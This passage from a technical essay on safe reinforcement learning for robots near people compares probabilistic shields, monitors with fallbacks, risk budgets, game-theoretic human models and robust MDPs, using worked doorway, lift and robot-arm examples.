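At each doorway, a person steps out undetected with probability $0.06/6=0.01$, so the risk over the run is $1-0.99^2=0.0199$. The monitor raises an alarm with probability $0.05+0.1\times0.94=0.144$. The robot goes safely with probability 0.846, so a collision-free passage takes on average

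$$\frac{0.846\times1+0.144\times3}{0.99}\approx1.29\ \text{steps},$$

or about 2.58 steps for both doorways.

The monitored robot is thus both safer and slightly faster than the one with the randomised strategy, because its monitor has a sensor that can usually detect whether anyone is behind the doorway. The strategy was computed for a robot that lacks this information.

If the designer adds the sensor and its error rates to the model, the other two approaches can use them too. After an alarm, the probability that someone is coming is $0.05/0.144$, or about 35 per cent. Without an alarm, it is about 1.2 per cent. A per-step shield with a threshold of 0.1 would therefore block "go" after an alarm and allow it otherwise, which is what the monitor and its fallback do.

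Synthesis could find an even faster strategy, such as one that obeys the alarm at the first doorway and ignores it at the second. This strategy has a risk of $1-0.99\times0.94=0.0694$ and takes about 2.29 steps. An engineer would probably reject it, since it means driving on when there is a 35 per cent chance of hitting somebody. But it meets the specification, which limits only the total risk. To exclude such behaviour, the designer would have to add a second limit, on the risk after an alarm.

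| Robot | Risk over the run | Steps without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Goes twice | 0.1164 | 2 |
| Best strategy without chance | 0.06 | 4 |
| Best randomised strategy | 0.1 | 2.61 |
| Classical shield | 0 | 6 |
| Per-step shield, if the agent always goes | 0.1164 | 2 |
| Monitor with fallback | 0.0199 | 2.58 |
| Strategy that uses the sensor and ignores the second alarm | 0.0694 | 2.29 |

The figure of 0.0199 depends on the monitor's detection rate, which somebody has to measure. A proof that the monitor evaluates its formula correctly would not establish the figure. To keep the total risk within 0.1, the monitor needs to detect only about 15 per cent of the people who step out, but for a limit of 0.001 it would have to detect 99.2 per cent.

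The risk also depends on how safe the fallback is. If one in ten of the waits after an alarm ended in a collision, the risk at each doorway would rise from 0.01 to 0.0244, and the total would more than double to 0.048.

A theorem in *RECREG* (2026) makes this dependence explicit for learning agents that have a safe policy in reserve. It guarantees a total risk of at most $\epsilon$ under two conditions. The safe policy must keep the risk within $\epsilon$ by itself from every starting state, and the risk budgets $\epsilon_0,\epsilon_1,\dots$ for the individual steps must satisfy

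$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\epsilon_t\;\leq\;\epsilon.$$

Budgets of 0.06 and 0.04 for the two doorways would let the robot try the first but not the second, while budgets of 0.05 each would let it try neither. If the run has no fixed end, the budgets have to shrink. They could be 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and so on, which add up to 0.1, but the tenth is already below 0.0001. The robot would then depend on its reserve policy for nearly everything it does later in the run.

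### Why no shield can be both safe and permissive

The per-step shield breaks the limit, and the classical shield is far stricter than the limit requires. Ideally, a shield would be both safe, meaning that every policy stays within the limit once the shield has corrected it, and permissive, meaning that the shield does not change any policy that already stays within the limit. The classical shield has both properties when the limit is zero. Heck and colleagues prove that for limits strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which no shield has both.

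Their proof needs only five states. Picture a lift that takes the robot to floor 1 or floor 2, each with probability 0.5. On either floor the robot can stop, which ends the run safely, or drive on, which always ends in a collision. The states are the lift, the two floors, the safe end and the collision. The limit on the risk is 0.5. Three policies matter:

| Policy | On floor 1 | On floor 2 | Risk |
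|---|---|---|---|
| A | Drive on | Stop | 0.5 |
| B | Stop | Drive on | 0.5 |
| C | Drive on | Drive on | 1 |

Policy C breaks the limit, so a safe shield has to change the policy's action on at least one floor. If the shield changes the action on floor 1, it also changes policy A, which reaches that floor with the same history and proposes the same action. Policy A is within the limit, so the shield is not permissive. If the shield changes policy C's action on floor 2 instead, it also changes policy B, which is within the limit too. No shield in this model can therefore be both safe and permissive.

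Changing the first move gives the same result for any other limit $\nu$ between 0 and 1. Let $x$ be the smaller of $\nu/2$ and $(1-\nu)/2$. The robot reaches each floor with probability $x$, collides immediately with probability $\nu-x$, and otherwise ends the run safely. Policies A and B have a risk of exactly $\nu$, and policy C has a risk of $\nu+x$. For a limit of 0.1, these risks are 0.1 and 0.15. At a limit of 1 the problem disappears, because a shield that never intervenes has both properties.

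A probability limit covers all the paths the robot might take, but a shield has a record of only one. When the robot is on floor 1, the record doesn't show what it would have done on floor 2. Classical shields avoid this problem because their limit is zero, which applies to each path separately. If no path contains a collision, the total risk is zero.

The same problem arises at the doorways when the agent acts randomly. Suppose it goes at the first doorway with probability 0.8 and otherwise waits. If it goes at the second doorway only after going at the first, its total risk is $0.8\times0.1164\approx0.093$. If it goes at the second only after waiting at the first, the risk is 0.06. Both are within the limit, but if it goes at the second doorway in either case, the risk is 0.105, which exceeds the limit. So once the agent has gone at the first doorway, whether going again keeps the total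 risk within the limit depends on what it would have done after waiting, and even a complete record of its past actions and their probabilities doesn't include that.

Synthesis doesn't have this problem, because it fixes the actions on both floors before the robot enters the lift. It can choose policy A, policy B or a mixture, whichever serves the task best, without having to accommodate an agent that might prefer another.

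### Guessing what happens on the other paths

A shield therefore has to rely on an assumption about the paths not taken. Heck and colleagues define one shield based on the best case for those paths and another based on the worst case.

The optimistic shield treats the agent as if it would act as safely as possible on every other path. It adds up the extra risk that the agent takes on the present one. Let $V_{\min}(s)$ be the lowest risk that any policy can achieve from state $s$, and $Q_{\min}(s,d)$ the lowest risk it can achieve after making choice $d$ there. If the robot has passed through states $s_0,\dots,s_t$ and made choices $d_1,\dots,d_{t+1}$, including the one it now proposes, its incurred risk is

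$$\sum_{k=0}^{t}\Pr(h_k)\,\bigl(Q_{\min}(s_k,d_{k+1})-V_{\min}(s_k)\bigr),$$

where $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of the path up to $s_k$. The shield allows the choice if this sum is at most $\nu-V_{\min}(s_0)$. Otherwise it restricts the agent to the safest actions.

In the doorway example, $V_{\min}$ is zero, so the robot can take a total risk of up to 0.1. Going at the first doorway adds 0.06. The robot reaches the second doorway with probability 0.94, so going there too would add $0.94\times0.06=0.0564$, for a total of 0.1164. This is over the limit, so the shield makes the robot wait.

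The pessimistic shield treats the agent as if it would act as dangerously as possible on every other path, and it allows risky choices only after enough caution. Its measure, the incurred safety, uses the highest possible risks instead of the lowest:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t}\Pr(h_k)\,\bigl(V_{\max}(s_k)-Q_{\max}(s_k,d_{k+1})\bigr).$$

The shield allows only the safest actions until this sum reaches $V_{\max}(s_0)-\nu$. The most dangerous policy goes at both doorways, so the sum must reach $0.1164-0.1=0.0164$. Going at the first doorway would add nothing, because the most dangerous policy does the same, so the shield makes the robot wait. Waiting lowers the highest possible risk from 0.1164 to 0.06, which adds 0.0564 to the sum. This exceeds 0.0164, so the shield lets the robot go at the second doorway.

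Under either shield, an agent that wants to go twice ends up going once and waiting once. Its risk is therefore 0.06 and it takes 4 steps, the same as the best strategy that makes no random choices. The shields differ when the agent wants to go and then wait. This plan is within the limit, and the optimistic shield doesn't interfere, but the pessimistic shield still blocks the first go.

The optimistic shield fails in the lift. On each floor, it allows the robot to drive on because it assumes the robot would have stopped on the other. It leaves Policy C unchanged, so a collision is certain although the limit is 0.5. The shield also allows the agent with a risk of 0.105, which goes at the first doorway with probability 0.8 and always goes at the second. The pessimistic shield allows only stopping on both floors.

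The incurred risk summed over all possible paths equals the amount by which a policy's risk exceeds the minimum. None of the terms is negative, so the part on one path can't be larger than the total, and a policy within the limit never exceeds the optimistic shield's allowance. Similarly, the incurred safety summed over all paths equals the amount by which a policy's risk falls short of the maximum. Once the part on a single path is large enough, the policy is within the limit whatever it does elsewhere, so the pessimistic shield can safely stop interfering.

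Each shield fully satisfies one of the two properties, safety and permissiveness, and a weaker version of the other. The optimistic shield is permissive, but it ensures only that the behaviour on each path, taken by itself, could belong to a policy that stays within the limit. The pessimistic shield is safe, but it may interfere whenever the behaviour so far could belong to a policy that breaks the limit.

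### Saturated shields

There is room between these extremes. Heck and colleagues call a shield saturated if it is safe and could not allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the lift, one saturated shield lets the robot drive on on floor 1 and makes it stop on floor 2. Another does the reverse. More generally, for any $p$ between 0 and 1, a shield can let the robot drive on with probability up to $p$ on floor 1 and up to $1-p$ on floor 2. The total risk is then at most

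$$\tfrac12\,p+\tfrac12\,(1-p)=\tfrac12.$$

Each of these shields allows policies that the others block, so none is more permissive than the others. Someone therefore has to decide where the robot may take risks, which a synthesised strategy also determines. A saturated shield still leaves the agent more choice than a synthesised strategy does, because the agent can take less risk than the shield allows.

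Heck and colleagues prove that every model has a saturated shield, but they have no general algorithm that computes one. Instead, they build towards one gradually from records of an agent's behaviour. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions. They add each recorded choice in turn if the most dangerous policy that the shield would then allow is still within the limit. The shield is safe at every stage and becomes more permissive over time. The order of the records matters, because a choice added early may use up risk that a more useful choice would need later.

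An online version can start without records. It blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, checks it after the run, and may allow it from the next run on. Updating the shield during a run would be quicker but unsafe. If the robot arrived on floor 1, the program would find that driving on there was acceptable, because the shield allowed nothing risky on floor 2. If the run then reached floor 2, the program would find that driving on was acceptable there too, so policy C would again pass unchanged.

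### How the shields compare in experiments

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four simulated models: a corridor with slippery cells and a pit, a battery-powered device that must serve as many requests as possible, and two grids on which a drone delivers parcels. The models have between 15 and about 87,000 states. They tested each model with three agents (a greedy one that disregards safety, a timid one and one that acts at random) and three risk limits.

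The table shows the results for the greedy agent with a limit of 0.2. In each cell, the first number is the probability of reaching a bad state and the second is the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The last column shows how many decisions the program could check per second, including simulation time, from the slowest model to the fastest.

| Shield | Corridor | Battery device | Small drone grid | Large drone grid | Checks per second |
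|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 0.479 | 0.240 | 0.912 | – |
| Classical | 0; 2% | 0; 77% | 0; 21% | 0; 16% | 2,200–2,900 |
| Per-step | 0.125; 74% | 0.479; about 100% | 0.240; about 100% | 0.139; 92% | 2,200–3,000 |
| Optimistic | 0.125; about 100% | 0.165; about 100% | 0.242; about 100% | 0.586; 97% | 1,500–2,400 |
| Pessimistic | 0; 2% | 0; 77% | 0; 21% | 0; 16% | 1,700–2,600 |
| Built from records | 0.125; 97% | 0.097; 91% | 0.200; 66% | 0.200; 74% | 1,600–2,300 |
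| Built online | 0.125; 94% | 0.062; 87% | 0.160; 54% | 0.197; 73% | 700–1,800 |
| Built from records, without memory | 0.125; 74% | 0.155; 92% | 0.054; 24% | 0; 16% | 1,200–2,500 |

In the corridor, the greedy agent stays within the limit on its own, so an ideal shield would never interfere. The classical shield blocks 98 per cent of the agent's choices. The pessimistic shield has a more refined definition but does no better here or on any of the other models. The shields built from records or online stay within the limit and allow far more of the agent's choices.

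The per-step shield in the table allows any action that adds no more than a fixed amount to the lowest achievable risk. It exceeded the limit on the battery device and the small drone grid. Across all models, agents and limits, it exceeded the limit in 12 of 36 cases. On the large drone grid, however, it allowed more choices than the shield built from records (92 against 74 per cent) at lower risk (0.139 against 0.200). A simple rule may suit a particular agent very well, but only a test with that agent can show this.

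In the last row, the constructed shield may use only the current state, not the history. This hardly matters on the battery device. On the large drone grid, such a shield allows no more than the classical one, because it can't distinguish an agent that has already taken a risk from one that hasn't.

The optimistic and online rows may understate the risk over longer runs, because Heck and colleagues estimated the risks for the optimistic, pessimistic and online shields from simulated runs of 50 steps and calculated the others by model checking. This probably explains why the optimistic shield's measured risk on the battery device was 0.165, compared with 0.479 without a shield, even though that shield allowed nearly everything. The online shield is proven to stay within the limit, but the optimistic shield isn't, and its true risk on the battery device could be above 0.2.

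Even at 700 checks per second, each decision takes less than 1.5 milliseconds, so speed is not an obstacle in these models. The constructed shields needed up to about 430 megabytes of memory, compared with less than 15 for the simpler ones. They also needed data; Heck and colleagues used a million recorded steps, although 40,000 were usually enough to come close to the final result. All of this requires a complete and correct MDP, which was available here because the environments were simulated.

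### An agent that declares its risk

The impossibility proof applies to shields that receive a history and a proposed choice, and nothing else. A shield could also require the agent to declare what it intends to do on the other paths. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attach a number $q$ to every state, the highest probability of harm still permitted from there on. At the start, $q$ equals the limit for the whole run. With each action $a$, the agent declares a new level $\alpha(s')$ for every state $s'$ that might come next. Its declaration has to satisfy

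$$\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\alpha(s')\;\leq\;q\qquad\text{and}\qquad\alpha(s')\;\geq\;\beta(s')\ \text{ for every } s'.$$

Here $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability of moving to $s'$, and $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound on the lowest risk achievable from $s'$. The first condition prevents the agent from allocating more risk than it has left, and the second prevents it from committing to a risk level that it could not meet.

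In the lift, with a limit of 0.5, the agent can declare a level of 1 for floor 1 and 0 for floor 2, which allows policy A. The reverse allows policy B. It can't declare 1 for both floors, so policy C is impossible. On the doorways, the agent starts with a level of 0.1. If it goes, a collision counts as level 1, so the level $\alpha$ at the second doorway has to satisfy

$$0.06\times1+0.94\,\alpha\leq0.1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\alpha\leq0.0426.$$

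Going with certainty at the second doorway would require a level of 0.06, but the agent may go with probability $0.0426/0.06\approx0.71$. This is the randomised strategy that synthesis found.

The whole run stays within the limit because, by the first condition, the level never rises on average. After any number of steps, the average level is therefore at most the starting value. The level is 1 in a state of harm, so the probability of harm can't exceed the average level, and therefore can't exceed the limit. The agent also never gets stuck, because Hamel-De le Court and colleagues choose $\beta$ so that every state has at least one permitted action.

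The guarantee holds during and after training. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the best policy behind this shield earns almost as much reward as the best of all policies within the limit. The gap shrinks as $\beta$ approaches the lowest achievable risk.

Of the shields described here, this one comes closest to what synthesis promises, which is a bound on harm and good performance. But the performance guarantee only ensures that a good policy remains available, and the agent still has to find it. The designer has to know the probabilities of everything relevant to safety. The designer also can't simply add the shield to a finished policy, because the agent has to learn to declare its risk.

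*ProSh* (2025) uses similar budgets when no model is available in advance. Its budget is an amount of expected harm, with later harm counting for less than earlier harm. The budget's properties hold only approximately: each step leaves the remaining budget unchanged on average, and from every state some policy can keep to it.

### The case for checking each step by itself

The simple per-step rule is still used, although its flaw was known from the start. Jansen and colleagues pointed out that a sequence of bad choices can make a violation very likely even if the shield allowed each of them. They considered a stricter rule that allows an action only if the risk stays below a limit even when all later decisions are the worst possible.

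In the doorway example, with a limit of 0.1, the stricter rule would block going at the first doorway and allow it at the second. With a limit of 0.05, it would block both going and waiting at the first doorway, because the worst possible risk is 0.1164 after going and 0.06 after waiting. Yet the robot could have avoided all risk by waiting at both doorways. Jansen and colleagues mention that such a shield may leave no permitted action or become too restrictive.

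*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* defends the per-step rule with an example much like the doorways. The probability of reaching a bad state within four steps may be at most 0.1, and an agent can choose a risky action B at most once without breaking this limit. Suppose the agent has just made its first move and now wants to choose B. The review considers three options:

- The shield allows B, because the agent can still meet the limit by avoiding B afterwards.
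- The shield allows B only if the agent did not choose it before.
- The shield never allows B.

The review favours allowing B. Never allowing B works in this example, but in general it leads to situations where the shield blocks every action even though safe policies exist. Taking earlier choices into account tends to make shields conservative and hard to compute, and it means blocking an action because of an earlier risk that did no harm. The review acknowledges that if B is allowed, the agent may choose it at every step and break the limit.

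The point about past risks is somewhat persuasive when people are involved. Once the robot has passed the first doorway without hitting anyone, going through the second exposes the person there to a risk of 0.06, regardless of what the robot did earlier. A limit on the whole run protects that person only if the robot has already taken a risk, and it is hard to see why their protection should depend on that.

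A limit on the whole run also depends on what counts as a run. If the robot starts a new run after every two doorways, it gets a new allowance of 0.1 each time. Ten runs, each using the full allowance, would have a total risk of 65 per cent. The per-step rule doesn't need a definition of a run, but it doesn't limit the total risk. The right rule depends on whether the designer wants to limit the risk of each encounter or the number of people the robot is likely to hit over a day or a year.

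Heck and colleagues have built shields that account for history and measured their speed, which weakens the argument that history makes shields hard to compute, at least for small models. That argument still matters in practice, because the shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ignores past risk to keep the computation manageable. As a result, the robot may still reach a state in which no action is safe enough.

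## What must be assumed about the human, and what if it is wrong?

Every guarantee about a system working near people depends on a model of the human, and the designer has to decide what the person can do in that model. In an example from *Let's Collaborate* (Muvvala, Amorese and Lahijanian, 2022), a robot arm shares a table with a person and has to build an arch from two supports with a green block on top. It can build on the side she can reach or on the far side, which she can't. Building within her reach takes 1 unit of energy if she leaves the blocks alone and 7 if she interferes. Building on the far side takes 5 units whatever she does.

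### A person who always interferes

The most cautious choice is to treat the person as an adversary who always takes the action that costs the robot most. Let $\mathrm{Val}(\sigma,\tau)$ be the energy the robot spends when it follows strategy $\sigma$ and the person follows strategy $\tau$. Among the strategies that finish the arch against every $\tau$, the robot picks one that achieves

$$\min_{\sigma}\;\max_{\tau}\;\mathrm{Val}(\sigma,\tau).$$

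In the worst case, building near the person takes 7 units and building on the far side takes 5, so the robot builds on the far side. The designer needs no data on how people behave, and the robot never uses more than 5 units. But it also uses 5 when the person would have left the blocks alone and 1 would have been enough.

Even an adversary can only do what the model allows, and here she can't reach the far side. Schlossman and colleagues had to assume more for their delivery robot. They assumed that nobody deliberately steps into a spot they see the robot heading for, that anyone in the way moves by the next time step because the robot asks them to, and that the robot needs at most two attempts to put down finished work. Even with these assumptions, their program found a strategy only if the worker's backlog started between 30 and 86.7 per cent of the maximum. Without the assumption about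 moving aside, a person could stand in the robot's way forever and no strategy would complete the task.

### Minimising regret

Muvvala, Amorese and Lahijanian keep the strategic opponent but change what the robot minimises. Regret is the extra energy the robot spends compared with the best it could have done against the same behaviour:

$$\mathrm{reg}(\sigma,\tau)=\mathrm{Val}(\sigma,\tau)-\min_{\sigma'}\mathrm{Val}(\sigma',\tau).$$

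| Robot's choice | Regret if she interferes | Regret if she leaves the blocks alone | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build near her | 7 − 5 = 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 2 |
| Build on the far side | 5 − 5 = 0 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 4 |

The robot minimises the largest regret, so it builds near the human. It must still finish the arch within a fixed energy budget, whatever she does. It can try the near side with a budget of 7 but not 6, because interference could raise the energy needed to 7.

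Muvvala and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm. In one run the budget was 10 units, and building an arch on the far side would have used 4. The arm began near the person, who moved one of the supports away. It then built the arch on the far side and used 6 units, 2 more than if it had planned for the worst case from the start. In another run, the arm had to line up three blocks, which would have needed 12 units on the far side but only 2 near a cooperative person. She interfered at first, so the arm worked on the far side. Her next intervention made it easier to finish near her, so the arm did.

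Regret depends on how much of its budget the robot has used and which options it passed up that would have used less. The program therefore unrolls the game into a much larger graph that records both. For the arch, a game of 48,843 states grew to 2.2 million with a budget of 10, which took 405 seconds and 6 gigabytes of memory. A budget of 18 gives the arm more chances to seek cooperation, but it took 898 seconds and 22 gigabytes. In 2023, Muvvala and Lahijanian reduced these requirements by representing the game with decision diagrams.

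A robot that has wasted 2 units of energy can still finish the arch, but it can't make up for a collision in the same way. A rule against collisions therefore belongs in the specification, which the strategy must satisfy whatever the human does, and not in the quantity used to measure regret.

### When no strategy can win

If the person can reach every place where the robot could build the arch and keeps moving the blocks, no strategy guarantees that the robot will finish it. In *Admissibility Over Winning* (Muvvala and Lahijanian, 2024), the robot then looks for a strategy that is still worth trying.

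One strategy dominates another if its cost is never higher, whatever the person does, and is lower for at least one way the person might behave. Failing to finish the task counts as an infinite cost. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it. Giving up is not admissible when the person might cooperate, because trying never has a higher cost and sometimes finishes the task.

Admissible strategies always exist, but there can be too many of them to be a useful guide. One of them might wait a thousand turns before picking up a block. Muvvala and Lahijanian therefore divide the states into three regions and add requirements in each:

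- In the winning region, the robot can finish whatever the person does. It chooses a strategy with the lowest worst-case cost and, among those, one that costs least if she cooperates.
- In the pending region, the robot can finish only if she lets it. If possible, it uses a safe-admissible strategy, which never makes the task impossible and always leaves some way to finish. Otherwise it uses a hopeful-admissible strategy, which assumes that she will not force the task to fail and prepares for the worst behaviour that remains.
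- In the losing region, the robot can't finish even with her help, so its choice makes no difference.

The robot is certain to finish from the winning region, but the guarantee is weaker elsewhere. A safe-admissible strategy guarantees only that the robot doesn't ruin its chances of finishing, and a hopeful strategy guarantees nothing if the person does something it assumes she won't. In one version of the arch task, the only action that rules out failure at the start is to do nothing, which never produces an arch. The robot therefore picks up a block, even though the person could then make it fail.

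In a test with three objects, the person could move a block to a place from which nobody could bring it back. The robot started with a hopeful strategy and went to grasp the block it needed. Once it held the block, a safe-admissible strategy existed, and from then on the person could delay the task but not make it impossible. The game had about 22,500 states, and each computation took at most 25 seconds.

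Hopeful strategies can be too optimistic. In the same test, the robot could also have gone to another block, hoping the person would move the first one to a suitable place herself. Similarly, in noughts and crosses, when the robot had to win and the person moved first, nearly every move counted as hopeful, so the robot had little reason to prefer any of them. When a draw also counted as success, the robot had a strategy that guaranteed success, and it still used its opponent's mistakes to win.

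Acting in the hope that the human will cooperate is reasonable when the robot risks only losing a block. If "failure" included collisions, the same definition would let a robot drive into someone's path on the assumption that she will step aside.

### A person who follows probabilities

If the person interferes with a known probability $p$, the game becomes an MDP. The average cost of building near her is

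$$1\times(1-p)+7p=1+6p,$$

which is below 5 as long as $p$ is less than two thirds. At $p=0.5$, the robot builds near her and spends 4 units on average. Half of its arches cost 7 units, however, so it could not promise to keep each one within a budget of 5. For any $p$ below two thirds, a robot that minimises regret makes the same choice without knowing $p$.

Muvvala, Amorese and Lahijanian object that the data these models need are hard to obtain and that people have aims of their own. In their 2024 work on stochastic games, Muvvala and colleagues add that it is unrealistic for the models to make a person's next action depend only on the current state.

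Their stochastic game combines chance with choice. Suppose the person is looking elsewhere with probability 0.7, and otherwise does whatever she likes. Building near her then costs on average at most

$$0.7\times1+0.3\times7=2.8\ \text{units}.$$

This bound depends on the 0.7 but not on what she wants when she is watching. The designer still has to assume other limits on her behaviour. In the model by Muvvala and colleagues, for example, she may hold on to a block but must eventually return it.

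A strategy can also exploit the mistakes a human model predicts. In noughts and crosses, Muvvala and colleagues asked for a strategy that minimised the person's chance of winning, in a model where markers sometimes land in a neighbouring cell. The robot placed its markers so that her best cell had empty neighbours, where her marker might land by accident. The robot would have gained less from this if she had placed her markers more accurately than the model predicted.

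### Are worst-case robots needlessly timid?

The argument against modelling the human as an adversary is that most people don't want the robot to fail. A robot that plans for sabotage avoids people, wastes energy and refuses tasks it could nearly always complete. Muvvala and colleagues call such a robot "unfriendly". Assuming the worst case can also be less cautious than it looks, because designers have had to cap the number of human interventions to get any strategy at all.

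A plan based on average human behaviour does not protect the rare person who behaves differently. If one person in a thousand steps in front of a robot that passes 200 people a day, the robot will meet such a person about every five days.

The disagreement is partly about what is at risk. The arch examples are about energy, where several good days can make up for a bad one, which isn't true of injuries. The regret method already treats the two kinds of requirement differently, since it holds the specification and the budget fixed for every behaviour and allows optimism only within those limits. A designer could likewise use the worst case for collisions and average behaviour for speed.

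This division fails when every useful action carries some risk of harm. The robot in the alley can't enter cell 1 while anyone is there. The designer must either accept a probability of harm or assume that people will not do certain things. Tumova and colleagues describe the same difficulty for underwater vehicles. If the designer allows for too strong a current, no plan may exist, but allowing for too weak a current can lead to catastrophic failure.

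### The doorways with a wrong probability

In the doorway example, a robot that went without waiting had a 0.06 probability of hitting someone at each doorway. Suppose the true probability is 0.12, perhaps because the designer collected the data during the holidays. The strategies and shields stay the same because they came from the old model. Going once and waiting once now has a risk of 0.12, which exceeds the limit of 0.1. If the per-step shield lets the agent go twice, the risk is

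$$1-0.88^2=0.2256.$$

If its detection rate holds, the monitor still misses one person in six. The risk is then 0.02 at each doorway and $1-0.98^2=0.0396$ over the run.

| Robot | Risk in the model (0.06) | True risk (0.12) | Highest true probability that keeps the risk within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best strategy without chance | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Best randomised strategy | 0.1 | 0.195 | 0.06 |
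| Classical shield | 0 | 0 | Any |
| Per-step shield, if the agent always goes | 0.1164 | 0.2256 | 0.051 |
| Monitor with fallback | 0.0199 | 0.0396 | 0.31 |
| Strategy that uses the sensor and ignores the second alarm | 0.0694 | 0.1376 | 0.087 |

The randomised strategy used the whole allowance, so any increase in the true probability breaks its guarantee. The deterministic strategy left 0.04 unused, so its guarantee holds up to a true probability of 0.10. Optimising against a precise limit removes the margin for errors in the model.

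The last column is useful before anyone knows the true probability. Tumova and colleagues describe a method for underwater vehicles that searches for a plan together with the largest disturbance the plan can withstand. An operator can then compare this limit with the day's currents before launching the vehicle. Similarly, someone could watch a doorway for a week before letting the robot use it.

The monitor's margin depends on its detection rate. If twice as many people step out as assumed and the sensor detects only half of them, the risk rises to 0.1164. Both could happen at once, for example if a school opens nearby and the sensor is worse at detecting children. At the true probability of 0.12, the monitor needs to detect about 57 per cent of the people who step out to keep the risk within the limit, compared with 15 per cent at the assumed probability.

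### What is likely and what is possible

The classical shield's risk stays at zero because its computation never used the 0.06, only the fact that going could lead to a collision and waiting could not. The guarantees for strategies against an adversary and for the recoverable states in a Simplex design also depend on what can happen in the model, such as how far a person can move in one step, but not on how often it happens.

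They fail when the model leaves out something that can happen. Suppose someone occasionally steps out just after the doorway seems clear, so that each wait carries a risk of 0.02. The classical shield still makes the robot wait twice, but the total risk is now 0.0396 instead of zero. This one missing event breaks the shield's guarantee, although doubling a probability already in the model had no effect on the shield.

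Probability limits such as "at most 0.1" depend on which events are possible and how likely they are. Some guarantees about completing the task depend only on which events are possible. In the stochastic game by Muvvala and colleagues, the person has a 5 per cent chance at every state of stopping her interference for good. If the true chance is 0.1 per cent, the robot will still finish with probability 1, as long as it can finish once she stops, but she will stop after about 1,000 states on average instead of 20. If she never stops, completion is no longer guaranteed.

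### Ranges instead of single numbers

A designer who is unsure of a probability can give the model a range. In a robust MDP, each action in each state has a set of possible probability distributions, $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$. After the robot chooses an action, an opponent picks the distribution in $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ that is worst for the robot. An adversarial human can be seen as the extreme case in which the set contains every distribution over the person's possible moves.

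The range can come from data. Suppose an observer sees a doorway used 300 times in conditions like those the robot will meet, and 18 times somebody would have stepped into its path. The estimate is 0.06, but it may be wrong. Hoeffding's inequality gives a range that contains the true probability with confidence $1-\delta$. After $n$ observations, it extends on either side of the estimate by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

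With 300 observations and 95 per cent confidence, the margin of error around the estimate of 0.06 is 0.078, so the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.138, which includes the disastrous 0.12. About 4,600 observations narrow the range to between 0.04 and 0.08. Other statistical methods give tighter ranges for rare events, but they also need a lot of data.

A larger model contains many probabilities, and the guarantee holds only if all of their ranges are right. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore divides the permitted error $\delta$ among them. With 100 probabilities, a range of 0.02 on either side requires about 10,400 observations for each, compared with 4,600 for a single probability. This number grows slowly as probabilities are added, but the designer has to collect that many observations for every action in every state.

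*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends to such ranges the shield for which an agent declares how much risk it will take in each possible next state. The declared levels now have to fit the remaining allowance under the worst distribution in the set. If the range at the doorways is 0.04 to 0.08 and the robot goes at the first, the level $\alpha$ it may declare for the second must satisfy

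$$0.08+0.92\,\alpha\leq0.1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\alpha\leq0.0217.$$

The robot may therefore go at the second doorway with a probability of up to $0.0217/0.08\approx0.27$, compared with 0.71 when it relied on the single estimate. If the true probability is 0.06, its risk is only about 0.075, but a run without a collision takes 3.48 steps on average instead of 2.61, because the robot has to allow for not knowing the probability exactly.

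The paper proves that, under mild conditions, this shield allows exactly the policies that are safe for the whole range. More data narrow the range, so the shield becomes less restrictive. In the paper's experiments, shields built from single estimates could violate the safety limit. Shields built from ranges keep the risk at or below 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. In the remaining 5 per cent of cases, the data are misleading and the limit may not hold.

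Planning for the worst distribution can leave several strategies tied. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes how to choose one that also does well in better conditions. The program first finds the strategies that are best in the worst case. If there is more than one, it compares them under the most favourable distribution, using only actions that are optimal in the worst case. If a single strategy comes out best, the robot can use it and keep its full guarantee, though the method lets the robot act less cautiously only where strategies were tied.

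### Shields that learn from data

If the robot collects the data in advance, no shield protects anyone during the collection. The adaptive shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead learns the probabilities while the agent trains. The designer specifies the states and which of them can follow each action. The program counts the observed transitions, estimates their probabilities and periodically recomputes the shield.

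One of its methods produces a single, smoothed estimate. Suppose an action has two possible outcomes, one harmless and one harmful. With a smoothing weight of 2, the estimated probability of harm after $n$ attempts, $d$ of them harmful, is

$$\frac{d+1}{n+2}.$$

The estimate is 0.5 before any attempts and falls to 0.1 after eight harmless ones. A shield with a limit of 0.1 would therefore block the action at first, so the agent would never make the eight attempts that could show the action to be acceptable.

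The same problem arises when the risk is known only as a range. If the risk of an action is between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, a robust shield uses the upper end and blocks the action. An optimistic shield uses the lower end and allows it, so the agent gathers data sooner. But if the true risk is 30 per cent, the agent breaks the limit while it learns. The agent can also explore at random among the permitted actions, though this can't provide data on actions that the shield blocks.

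An optimistic shield may be a reasonable choice in a simulator, but a robot near people can correct the shield's optimism only through collisions, unless it can learn from near misses or from watching people while it stands still. The method also assumes that the probabilities never change and that the designer has listed every possible outcome. More data will not correct an omission unless someone updates the list.

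### Noticing that the model fits badly

A robot can also check its human model against the person's actual behaviour. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) describes a robot that keeps its model but continually updates its confidence in that model. The robot plans efficiently when its predictions are good and allows for a wider range of human movements when they are poor.

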